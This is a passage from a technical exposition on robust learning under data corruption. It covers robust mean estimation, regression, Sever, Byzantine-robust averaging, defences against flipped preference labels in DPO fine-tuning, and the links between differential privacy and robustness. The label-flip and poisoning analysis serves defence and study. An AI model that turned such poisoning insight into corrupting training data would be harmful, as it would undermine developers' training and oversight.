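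Somebody with a fast learner for the clean average could solve this problem by comparing the learner's output with the plain average of the points received. Data from the standard Gaussian are clean, so the two agree to within the learner's error $\alpha$. Data from the mixture are equivalent to a clean Gaussian sample in which an adversary has replaced a share $\eta$ of the points. The clean average, taken before the replacement, is about $\eta t$ from the plain average, so the learner's output is also about that far away, give or take $\alpha$. If $\eta t$ is, say, $21\alpha$, the comparison distinguishes the two sources.

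So if the testing problem is hard, recovering the clean average is hard too. The evidence for its hardness comes from the low-degree framework, which asks how well a polynomial of the data can separate the two sources. For polynomials $f$ of degree at most $k$, the measure of success is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_k = \sup_{f}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixture}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{Gaussian}}[f^2]}}.$$

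If this stays bounded for degrees somewhat larger than $\ln n$ as the problem grows, the framework predicts that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

A polynomial of that degree can detect what the filter detects. One example is the sum of the tenth powers of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which has degree 20 in the data if the average is treated as known. In the original attack, the eigenvalue of 2 contributes 1,024 to this sum, and the other 99, none of which exceeds about 1.21, contribute at most 670 in total.

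Chen and colleagues show that low-degree polynomials fail to detect the hidden cluster unless, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{d\,\eta^2}{\alpha^4}.$$

This agrees with the eigenvalue argument. A shift of order $\alpha$ requires additional variance of order $\alpha^2/\eta$, which exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$ exactly when $n$ exceeds $d\eta^2/\alpha^4$. With $d = 100$ and $\eta = 1\%$, an error of 0.032 requires about 10,000 points, 0.02 about 60,000, and 0.01 a million. Sum-of-squares needs the same number of points up to constant and logarithmic factors, so if the prediction is right, no fast algorithm can use substantially fewer.

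The low-degree prediction is evidence that the problem is hard, but it is not a proof, even assuming P ≠ NP. Nobody has a precise conjecture for when low-degree hardness implies real hardness, and earlier attempts at one had counterexamples. The framework has nevertheless correctly predicted the limits of efficient algorithms for many statistical problems, and it tends to agree with other evidence, such as lower bounds for sum-of-squares. In the known failures, the problem usually has hidden algebraic structure, or structure from lattices (regular grids of points), which a specialized algorithm can exploit. Chen and colleagues see no such structure in a randomly placed Gaussian cluster, which makes the prediction fairly credible here.

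Their calculation also assumes that the adversary changes at least about $\sqrt n$ points, which is 100 in the running example. For much smaller numbers the gap can disappear. A length check limits the damage to order $\eta\sqrt d$, which is less than $\sqrt{\eta\sqrt{d/n}}$ if $\eta$ is below $1/\sqrt{dn}$. In the example, the length check is therefore both the simplest defence and the better one when the adversary changes fewer than about ten points.

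A larger limitation, which Iverson and colleagues point out, is that the argument covers only learners that recover the clean average. Someone who only wants a small shift may use any estimator that is accurate for $\mu$. Such an estimator can differ from the plain average by about 0.1 even on clean data, so comparing the two no longer solves the testing problem, and the hardness proof no longer applies. The sum-of-squares learner has a shift of order $\eta+\sqrt{\eta\sqrt{d/n}}$, up to logarithms, while the lower limit for any accurate estimator is of order $\eta+\sqrt{\eta d/n}$. It is an open question whether some other fast and accurate estimator can reach that limit.

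## From averages to trained models

The average of a dataset is the vector $\theta$ that minimizes the mean of $\tfrac12\|x_i-\theta\|^2$ over the points. Most trained models also minimize an average loss, and their clean estimate is the minimizer on the clean data. Bounds for averages carry over to these models because training uses the data through averages, either of gradients or of products of inputs and responses.

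### Least squares

Suppose each of the 10,000 clean points is now a pair. The input $x_i$ is a Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions with mean zero and identity covariance, and the response is $y_i = w\cdot x_i + e_i$, with noise of standard deviation 1. The clean estimate is the ordinary least-squares fit,

$$w_{\mathrm{OLS}} = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i,$$

which lies about $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.1$ from the true coefficients $w$. Replacing one pair with an input of ordinary length and a response of 1,000 moves the fit by about 1. Less conspicuous pairs also do harm. If $w = 0$ and the adversary plants 100 pairs with input $(1,1,\ldots,1)$ and response 3, the fit moves by about 0.15. The inputs pass a length check, and about 27 genuine responses lie at least as far from zero.

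The matrix in the formula is close to the identity, so the fit is nearly the average of the vectors $y_i x_i$, and one could run a robust mean estimator on these products. Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their work on regression with corrupted responses, note that an early method reduced regression to mean estimation, with an error that grows with the length of $w$. Larger responses make the products vary more. Their variance in every direction is at least $1+\|w\|^2$, so a coefficient vector $w$ of length 10 makes the error about ten times as large.

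Chen and colleagues recover the clean fit with a sum-of-squares program similar to the one for the mean. It searches for repaired pairs $(x'_i, y'_i)$ that differ from the received ones in at most $\eta n$ places and whose inputs have a covariance close to the identity. A new condition limits the responses. It must be possible to write them as $y'_i = a_i + b_i$, where $a$ is short and $b$ is flat:

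$$\sum_i a_i^2 \le C\,\eta n\ln(1/\eta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad |b_i| \le C\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}\ \text{ for every } i,$$

with $C$ a constant. When $w$ is small, the clean responses are almost standard Gaussian and meet this condition. The 100 largest of them, in absolute value, go into $a$ and the rest into $b$. The squares in $a$ then add up to about 850, compared with 10,000 for all the responses, and no entry of $b$ exceeds about 2.6.

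The condition limits the sum of squares of any small group of responses, without the program having to check every group. Let $S$ be the set of at most $2\eta n$ places where the repaired pairs differ from the clean ones. Only these can make the two averages of $y_ix_i$ differ. For any unit vector $u$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the contribution of the repaired pairs in $S$:

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i\in S} y'_i\,(x'_i\cdot u)\Big| \ \le\ \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i\in S} y_i'^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(x'_i\cdot u)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

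The first sum is at most of order $\eta\ln(1/\eta)$, because $(a_i+b_i)^2 \le 2a_i^2+2b_i^2$, the short part has a small total, and the flat part has small entries in only $2\eta n$ places.

For the second sum, the program keeps the average of $(x'_i\cdot u)^2$ over all the points close to 1. The pairs outside $S$ are clean, and by stability they already account for nearly all of that. What remains for $S$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}+\eta\ln(1/\eta)$. The clean pairs in $S$ obey the same limits, so the total error is of order

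$$\eta\ln(1/\eta) + \sqrt{\eta\ln(1/\eta)\sqrt{d/n}}.$$

Apart from logarithms, this is the rate for the mean. With the logarithms but without the constants, the proven bound is 0.07 for a million points and 0.11 for 10,000, so in the example it is no smaller than the sampling error. The proof requires about $d/\eta$ points, which is 10,000 here, and assumes that the covariance of the inputs is known. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that fast algorithms need on the order of $d^2$ points when the covariance is unknown.

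If $w$ is large, the responses are large too and the split fails. Chen and colleagues then run three programs in sequence:

1. The first applies the split to the residuals $y'_i - w'\cdot x'_i$, with $w'$ as another unknown, and finds $w$ to within a constant.
2. The second searches near that estimate and reduces the error to order $\sqrt{\eta\ln(1/\eta)}+\sqrt{d/n}$, or about 0.3 in the example.
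3. The third fits what is left after subtracting the second estimate. Treating the covariance as exactly the identity causes an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the length of the remaining coefficients, which is now only about $0.1\times0.3 = 0.03$.

All three programs use the same data, so the adversary can influence where the later ones start. The proof deals with this by showing that, with high probability, the clean data meet the conditions simultaneously for every starting point within a constant distance of $w$.

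### From gradient error to parameter error

Most models have no formula like the one for least squares, so they are trained by methods such as gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step against the average gradient of the loss. A robust version replaces that average with a robust estimate. Let $F$ be the average loss on the clean data and $\theta^*$ its minimizer. Suppose the robust estimate $g(\theta)$ is within $r$ of the clean gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ at every $\theta$.

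Suppose also that $F$ is strongly convex with constant $m$, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $m$ in every direction. Then

$$\big(\nabla F(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta^*)\big)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*) \ \ge\ m\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

If training stops at a point $\hat\theta$ where $g(\hat\theta)=0$, the clean gradient there has length at most $r$. At $\theta^*$ the clean gradient is zero, so the left side is at most $r\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$, and dividing by $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$ gives

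$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\| \ \le\ \frac rm.$$

Training doesn't have to reach such a point exactly. If the gradient of $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and the step size $s$ is at most $1/L$, each step multiplies the distance to $\theta^*$ by at most $1-sm$ and adds at most $sr$. After $T$ steps the distance is at most $(1-sm)^T\|\theta_0-\theta^*\| + r/m$. For the mean, the gradient at $\theta$ is $\theta - \bar X$ and $m = 1$, so $r/m$ is the error of the robust mean. With $m = 0.01$, the same gradient error allows the parameters to be a hundred times as far from $\theta^*$.

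The bound on $g$ must hold at every $\theta$ that training visits, and the adversary can influence which ones those are, so proving it for one fixed $\theta$ is not enough. For least squares, the gradients $x_i(x_i\cdot\theta-y_i)$ are also more spread out when $\theta$ is far from $w$, and $r$ grows with that spread. The argument still works if $r$ is at most $a+b\|\theta-\theta^*\|$ with $b<m$, and it then gives a distance of $a/(m-b)$.

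Without convexity, we can guarantee only that the clean-data gradient at $\hat\theta$ is small. For example, the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$ has two minima, at 1 and −1. Training on clean data from a starting point of 0.01 begins with a gradient of about −0.01 and ends at 1. If an adversary adds 0.02 to every gradient, the first step reverses direction and training ends near −1. The clean gradient is small there and the clean loss is close to its minimum, but the parameter is about 2 away from its clean value.

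The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires $\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(F(\theta)-F_{\min})$ for some $\mu>0$, and some non-convex losses satisfy it. Under this condition, a gradient of length $r$ implies a loss within $r^2/(2\mu)$ of the minimum. This bounds the loss but not the parameters.

### Sever

Estimating the gradient robustly at every step is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed checking for outliers only after ordinary training has finished:

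1. Train the model as usual on the current points.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component along $v$.
5. If the scores are small in total, return the parameters. Otherwise draw a random threshold between zero and the largest score, delete the points above it, and train again.

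This method applies the filter to gradients. At the trained parameters of an unconstrained model, the gradients of all the training points sum to zero. If 1% of the points are bad and the clean ones have an average gradient of length $h$, the bad ones must have an average gradient of length $99h$ in the opposite direction. Bad points that keep the parameters far from a clean optimum therefore give the gradients a large variance.

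The theorem assumes that the good points' gradients have standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in every direction, at every parameter value, and that their average is within $\sigma\sqrt\eta$ of the gradient of the target loss. With probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the size of the target loss's gradient is of order $\sigma\sqrt\eta$ plus the base learner's own error. The dimension does not appear in this bound. If the loss is strongly convex with constant $m$, the excess loss is of order $\eta\sigma^2/m$. The target can be the expected loss on new data or, with a slightly larger $\sigma$, the loss on the clean training set.

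One of the two real datasets came from drug discovery and had 3,084 training points in 410 dimensions. The model for it was a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients). The other dataset consisted of emails from Enron and had 4,137 training points in 5,116 dimensions. Its model was a linear spam classifier.

| Dataset and added outliers | Test error on clean data | Sever | Other defences |
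|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, 10% (squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Enron spam, 1% (misclassified) | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

With 3% outliers in the Enron data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some bad emails had zero gradient after the first round because the corrupted classifier labelled them as the attacker wanted, so Sever could detect them only after removing others. A third round of deletion brought the error back to at most 7.4%. These results apply only to the attacks tried, since the theorem would need on the order of $d/\eta$ points, or 500,000 emails. The experimenters also tuned the penalty on uncorrupted data, which a real defender doesn't have.

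Methods for regression have improved a lot since then. Sever's theorem for least squares requires about $d^5/\eta^2$ points, which is $10^{14}$ in the running example, and gives an error of order $\sqrt\eta$, though it assumes only that the inputs have bounded fourth moments. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues list later algorithms that recover $w$ with nearly the best possible error, including one from 2023 that runs in near-linear time under Huber's mixture. The method of Chen and colleagues goes further in one respect, by targeting the clean fit itself with about $d/\eta$ points.

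### Robust averaging without a distribution

In distributed learning, many machines compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server, which averages them. Some machines may be Byzantine, meaning that they are faulty or hostile and can send any vector. Researchers in this field developed a definition of robust averaging that assumes nothing about where the vectors come from.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule $A$ for combining $n$ vectors $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

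$$\big\|A(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar x_S\big\|^2 \ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The server doesn't know which $n-f$ machines are honest, so the output has to be close to the average of every group that might be. How close depends on the spread within that group.

No rule can have $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose $n-f$ machines send 0 and $f$ send 1. If the honest machines are those that sent 0, their values have no spread, so the output must be exactly 0. But the honest group might instead consist of all $f$ machines that sent 1 and $n-2f$ of those that sent 0. Its average is then $p = f/(n-f)$ and its spread is $p(1-p)$. The output of 0 has squared error $p^2$, so $p^2\le\kappa\,p(1-p)$, which gives $\kappa\ge f/(n-2f)$.

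For the 10,000 points of the running example with $f = 100$, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is about 0.01. The squared distance of a clean point from the average is about 100, so the definition guarantees an error of at most about 1, ten times the sampling error. The filter does far better because it uses the variance in each direction separately, which is about 1, whereas this definition adds up the spread over all 100 directions. More points don't lower this bound, since the spread of individual points stays the same. The floor for Gaussian data is only of order 0.01.

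The bound is more useful when each vector is an average. If 100 machines hold 100 points each from the same source, and one machine is bad, the spread falls from 100 to 1 and the bound from 1 to 0.1. As the data per machine grows, the bound goes to zero. This requires the bad points to be on one machine, since an adversary who can change any 100 points could corrupt one on every machine. If the machines hold data from different sources, as hospitals with different patients do, the spread of their gradients approaches some $G^2 > 0$ and the error remains, because a hostile machine can always pass for an honest one with unusual data.

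Many popular rules fall short of the best $\kappa$. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median have a $\kappa$ of about 1 even when few machines are bad. Allouah and colleagues repair them by first replacing each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, which brings $\kappa$ down to order $f/n$. Gradient descent with such a rule ends, after enough steps, at parameters where

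$$\|\nabla F(\hat\theta)\|^2 \ \le\ 4\kappa G^2,$$

and no algorithm can improve on the order $(f/n)\,G^2$. Here $F$ is the average loss of the honest machines. The bad machines' original data do not count towards it, so this target differs somewhat from the clean estimate used so far.

A fixed $G$ is unrealistic even for least squares, where the honest gradients drift apart as the parameters move away from the optimum. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow a spread of $G^2+B^2\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2$ and prove that the remaining squared gradient is of order

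$$\frac{\kappa\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise that arises because each machine computes its gradient on a small random batch. If every machine sends a running average of its recent gradients, the $\sigma^2$ disappears from this floor. Matching lower bounds show that the $G^2$ part can't be removed. The bound becomes infinite when $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1. For $B = 2$ and the best possible $\kappa$, this happens when one machine in six is bad.

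*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives an earlier lower bound from two problems that have different minima but for which a robust rule can return identical outputs, much like the two sources that look alike. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) splits proofs about robust training into two parts. The first bounds the error of the averaging rule, and the second applies general theory for gradient descent with inexact gradients, including accelerated versions.

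### Corrupted preference labels

Developers fine-tune language models on preference data, in which people compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these pairs to raise the probability of the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones. An adversary who flips labels can change which responses the model learns to favor.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) bound how far the result of robust training on $N$ pairs can be from the result of standard DPO on the clean labels, whichever $K$ or fewer labels the adversary flips. Their model gives each response a fixed feature vector of length at most 1 and learns only a vector of weights $\theta$ on the features. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$. Flipping the label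 changes that pair's gradient by exactly $\beta v_i$, where $\beta$ is a setting of DPO. This change doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the defender can compute its size, $s_i = \beta\|v_i\|$, for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are wrong.

Their method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$ and trains on the rest. The gradient error $\Delta$ then comes partly from the flipped pairs that remain, which contribute at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $\delta$ is the largest remaining $s_i$, and partly from the loss of genuine pairs. If training stays in a bounded region where the loss has curvature at least $m$, then by the argument for gradient descent, the weights stay within $\Delta/m$ of those from clean training after any number of steps. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' response distributions, a measure of how much they differ,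 is at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/m)^2$.

Deleting pairs doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee. Without any defence, $K$ flips change the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ largest $s_i$, divided by $N$. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have $s_i = 1$, the others have 0.1, and $K = 100$. The undefended bound is 0.010. Trim-K reduces the maximum effect of surviving flips to 0.001, but the bound on the effect of losing genuine pairs is 0.011, which brings the total to 0.012. The actual effect of losing those pairs may be much smaller, but the defender can't compute it without the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't rank methods.

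The curvature $m$ is a bigger problem. In the main experiment, $\beta$ is 1 and the features have 384 dimensions. If the feature differences vary in all of them, $m$ is at most about 0.0026. A gradient error of 0.01 then allows the weights to move by almost 4 and the KL divergence to reach about 7, but the measured divergences were mostly below 0.4. A quadratic penalty on the distance from the starting weights increases the curvature, but it also pulls the result away from clean DPO.

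The experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit responses and flipped 30% of the labels. The table gives the KL divergence from the model trained on clean labels.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest $s_i$ | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the quadratic penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
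| Correction designed for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Method designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction for random flips is the best method in the first column and the worst in the last, so its rank depends heavily on the attack family. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K does worse than no defence because it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs.

Several recent methods assume that flips follow a random process. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models how the chance of a flip depends on the pair and proves that, with unlimited data, its loss has the same minimizer as the original loss on clean labels. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.381 under random flips, and from 0.666 to 0.526 when flips depend on the features. The method needed clean validation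 data for tuning. Neither result covers an adversary who chooses the flips.

Other proofs cover adversaries but target the best policy instead of the clean estimate. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) lets the adversary corrupt a share of the pairs. Its method learns a set of plausible reward functions, then picks a policy that does well under even the unfavourable ones. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this to several agents with linear rewards. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it, up to a fixed total.

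Accuracy is a poor measure of how far corrupted labels have moved a model's output from its clean-data estimate. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models, which score responses, on data with randomly swapped labels. With 30% of labels swapped, a model based on DeBERTa still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses had already halved when about 16% were swapped. For a model based on Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at about 33%.

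### Deep networks

None of these theorems shows that a deep network trained on corrupted data ends up close to the network that clean data would have produced. Sever's theorem and the results for distributed learning allow non-convex losses, but they guarantee only a small gradient of the clean loss. They also assume a limit on the spread of the gradients. For Sever, this limit must hold at all possible weights, which nobody can check for a large network. The clean estimate is also ambiguous, because two training runs on the same clean data usually end at different weights if they start from different random weights.

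Yang and colleagues' proof covers only fixed features. They explain that in a network, a flipped label's effect on the gradient changes as the weights change, so scores computed before training may be wrong later, and the loss no longer has guaranteed curvature. They also tested the method on a network with eight hidden units and 30% of the labels flipped. The KL divergence from clean training was 0.213 for standard DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K alone, 0.141 for the quadratic penalty alone, and 0.115 for the penalty with Trim-K.

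The theory applies to part of a deep network if developers train the lower layers on trusted data, freeze them, and fit only a final linear layer to the suspect data. With a convex loss and a quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the curvature is at least $\lambda$, so a gradient error of $r$ moves the final layer by at most $r/\lambda$ from where clean data would put it under the same penalty.

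## Differential privacy as a source of guarantees

The proofs for trained models needed convexity, fixed features or a limit on the spread of the gradients. Differential privacy needs none of these. It gives a bound for any model, including a deep network, provided that training adds enough randomness. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A learner $M$ that makes random choices is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record, and for every event $E$,

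$$\Pr[M(X)\in E] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in E].$$

For example, suppose we want to publish the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. We add random noise $z$ with density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon n|z|}$. Changing one number moves the average by at most $1/n$, so it changes the probability density of any published value by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise is typically about 0.001.

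### When k records change

An adversary who corrupts $k$ records could do so one at a time, and each change multiplies a probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$\Pr[M(Y)\in E] \ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)\in E].$$

This property is called group privacy. Let $E$ be the outcome that an attacker wants, and suppose it has probability 1% on clean data. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the factor is $e \approx 2.7$, so the attacker can raise the probability to at most 2.7%. If $k = 100$, the factor is about 22,000 and the bound is 220, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In this example, the bound exceeds 1 once 47 records are changed, regardless of the dataset's size.

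Group privacy can therefore protect against a few bad records, but not against a fixed share of a large dataset. At $\eta = 1\%$, a million records include 10,000 bad ones, and the factor is $e^{1000}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the factor but adds noise. To keep the factor at $e$ for 100 changes among 10,000 numbers, $\varepsilon$ must be 0.01. The noise in the average is then about 0.01, which is as far as those 100 changes could move the average without noise.

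### Two different promises

Differential privacy limits the distribution of outputs for every dataset, even unrealistic ones, whereas a closeness bound limits the outputs themselves, but only when the clean data are typical.

A learner isn't necessarily private just because changing one record barely shifts its output. Changing one of 10,000 Gaussian numbers moves their median by only about 0.00025, but the median is deterministic, so that change can lower the probability of one exact output from 1 to 0, which no finite $\varepsilon$ allows. Adding noise much larger than 0.00025 would hide the change on Gaussian data, but the same noise would be too small for a dataset of 5,001 zeros and 5,000 copies of 1,000, where changing one zero to 1,000 moves the median from 0 to 1,000. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) describes both obstacles to privacy, which has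 to hold in the worst case and hide changes to ordinary records as well as to outliers.

A private learner can also violate a closeness bound. Its answers may differ greatly between two runs on the same clean data, as long as each answer is about as likely on the corrupted data. For example, a learner that ignores its data is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = 0$, even if it picks its answers at random.

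### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

Despite these differences, there is a general way to make a robust estimator private. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, give each possible answer $\theta$ a score. The score is the smallest number of records one would have to change for the robust estimator to return something within a small distance $\alpha_0$ of $\theta$. The private learner then draws an answer at random, with

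$$\Pr[\theta] \ \propto\ e^{-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{score}(\theta)/2}.$$

Changing one record changes every score by at most 1. Each weight and the normalizing sum therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so the learner is $\varepsilon$-differentially private.

For example, suppose a learner estimates the median of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 20, and $\alpha_0 = 0$. The answer 4 has score 0. The answers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 have score 1 because changing one number can make any of them the median. The answers 1, 8, 9, 10 and 11 have score 2, and the other ten have score 3. With $\varepsilon = 2$, each additional change divides an answer's weight by $e$. The learner returns 4 with probability 25% and a number from 2 to 7, including 4, with probability 71%. It returns an answer with score 3 with probability 12%, because there are ten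 of them.

The number of bad answers matters even more in $d$ dimensions, where the volume of a ball grows like the $d$-th power of its radius. Suppose the robust estimator's error is at most $\alpha(t/n)$ when $t$ records are bad. An answer with score $t$ then lies within $\alpha_0+\alpha(t/n)$ of the target. All answers within $\alpha_0$ of the robust estimate have score 0, and comparing the two volumes gives

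$$\Pr[\mathrm{score}=t] \ \le\ \Big(\frac{\alpha_0+\alpha(t/n)}{\alpha_0}\Big)^{d}\,e^{-\varepsilon t/2}.$$

If $\alpha_0$ is about the robust error with $d/\varepsilon$ corrupted records, the exponential factor makes scores much above $d/\varepsilon$ unlikely. The private learner is therefore about as accurate as the robust estimator would be with $d/\varepsilon$ corrupted records. In the running example with $\varepsilon = 1$, $d/\varepsilon$ is 100 records, which is also the number the adversary may corrupt.

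The argument also requires a known limit $R$ on the length of $\mu$, since otherwise there would be infinitely many bad answers. This limit adds about $d\ln R/\varepsilon$ to the number of records needed. A weaker form of privacy, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, allows an extra $\delta$ on the right-hand side of the definition. With this form, $R is unnecessary if the robust estimator also has a robustness property that holds for every dataset.

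Counting volumes this way can require more records than necessary. Under the general argument, keeping the largest error in any coordinate below $\alpha$ takes about $d/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ records for privacy, or 1,000 for $d = 100$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Hopkins and colleagues reduce this to about 300, up to logarithmic factors, by using a robust estimator that is rarely wrong in many coordinates at once.

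Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) independently introduced the same construction in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. They point out that it preserves accuracy but not running time, because computing a score means searching over all possible changes to the dataset. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this difficulty for some problems by defining the score with sum-of-squares. The answers with a score below any given level then form a convex set, so sampling from the distribution takes polynomial time. This is why Chen and colleagues needed a sum-of-squares program for the clean average.

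### From private to robust

In the other direction, suppose a private learner gives a good answer on the clean data $X$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. "Good" can mean within $r$ of the clean average. Applying group privacy to the bad answers shows that on any $Y$ with $\eta n$ changed records,

$$\Pr[M(Y)\text{ is not good for }X] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon\eta n}\,\beta.$$

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) make this argument in *Privacy Induces Robustness*. It gives a closeness bound for every attack, with the failure probability taken over the learner's random choices, but only if $\beta$ is extremely small. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 100 changes, the factor is about $3\times10^{43}$, so keeping the failure probability below one in a thousand requires a $\beta$ below $4\times10^{-47}$. For a fixed share of corrupted data, $\beta$ must shrink exponentially with $n$.

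Running a differentially private learner many times on the same data and combining the answers makes it more reliable, but does not much increase the number of changes to the data that it can withstand. After $m$ runs, the failure probability $\beta$ falls like $e^{-cm}$ for some constant $c$, while the privacy parameter rises from $\varepsilon$ to $m\varepsilon$ because each run reveals more about the records. The number of changes the learner can withstand is about $\ln(1/\beta)$ divided by the privacy parameter, so it stays near $c/\varepsilon$.

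The weaker $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ form also requires a very small $\delta$, because the bound becomes $e^{\varepsilon\eta n}(\beta+\eta n\delta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 changes and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the bound exceeds 2 even if $\beta$ is zero.

Georgiev and Hopkins note that the best private estimators often have a small enough $\beta$. Their result also implies that limits on robust learners apply to private ones. For example, testing whether a Gaussian's covariance is the identity requires on the order of $d$ points without privacy, but private learners with a high enough success probability need on the order of $d^2$.

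### Why the clean average became a target

Earlier private estimators estimated $\mu$, and their error bounds held only up to constant factors. Chen and colleagues wanted a private estimator whose squared error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by only a vanishing fraction, so they had to privately estimate the posterior mean, which is a rescaled average of the clean data. The score-based construction still works when the target is a function of the clean data instead of $\mu$, so they needed a robust estimator of the clean average.

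We can get the private error rates by replacing $\eta$ with $d/(\varepsilon n)$ in the robust rates. For $\varepsilon$ up to about 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the distances to the clean posterior mean are

$$\underbrace{\frac{d+\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon n}}_{\text{slow learner}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{d^{3/4}+\ln^{3/4}(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{3/4}} + \frac{d+\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon n}}_{\text{polynomial-time learner}}.$$

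The table evaluates them for $d = 100$ and an ordinary $\beta$, whose logarithm is small compared with $d$.

| Points | $\varepsilon$ | Sampling error | Slow learner | Additional term for the fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In the first row, privacy raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0101 for the slow learner and to about 0.0118 for the fast one. With 10,000 points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, privacy reduces accuracy at least as much as sampling does.

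Under these rates, a tiny $\beta$ can also add little to a learner's distance. At $\beta = 4\times10^{-47}$, $\ln(1/\beta)$ is 107, so the slow learner's distance rises only from 0.01 to about 0.02. By the argument of Georgiev and Hopkins, that learner would withstand 100 arbitrary changes, ignoring the omitted constants.

Chen and colleagues obtain the same two rates for private linear regression. They also use the private-to-robust direction to extend their low-degree evidence to private learners, which suggests that no fast private learner can do substantially better. That evidence matches the fast learner's rate only when the failure probability $\beta$ is about $e^{-d}$, so a better fast learner with a failure probability of, say, 1% remains possible.

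### Private training as a defence

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proposed privacy as a general defence against poisoning. In their setup, the attacker tries to minimise a loss, such as the squared distance from the trained model to the one the attacker wants. If the loss is never negative, changing $k$ records can't reduce its average below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value on clean data. Dividing the average loss by $\tau$ therefore takes at least $\ln\tau/\varepsilon$ changes. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker must change at least 7 records to halve it and at least 47 to reduce it to a hundredth.

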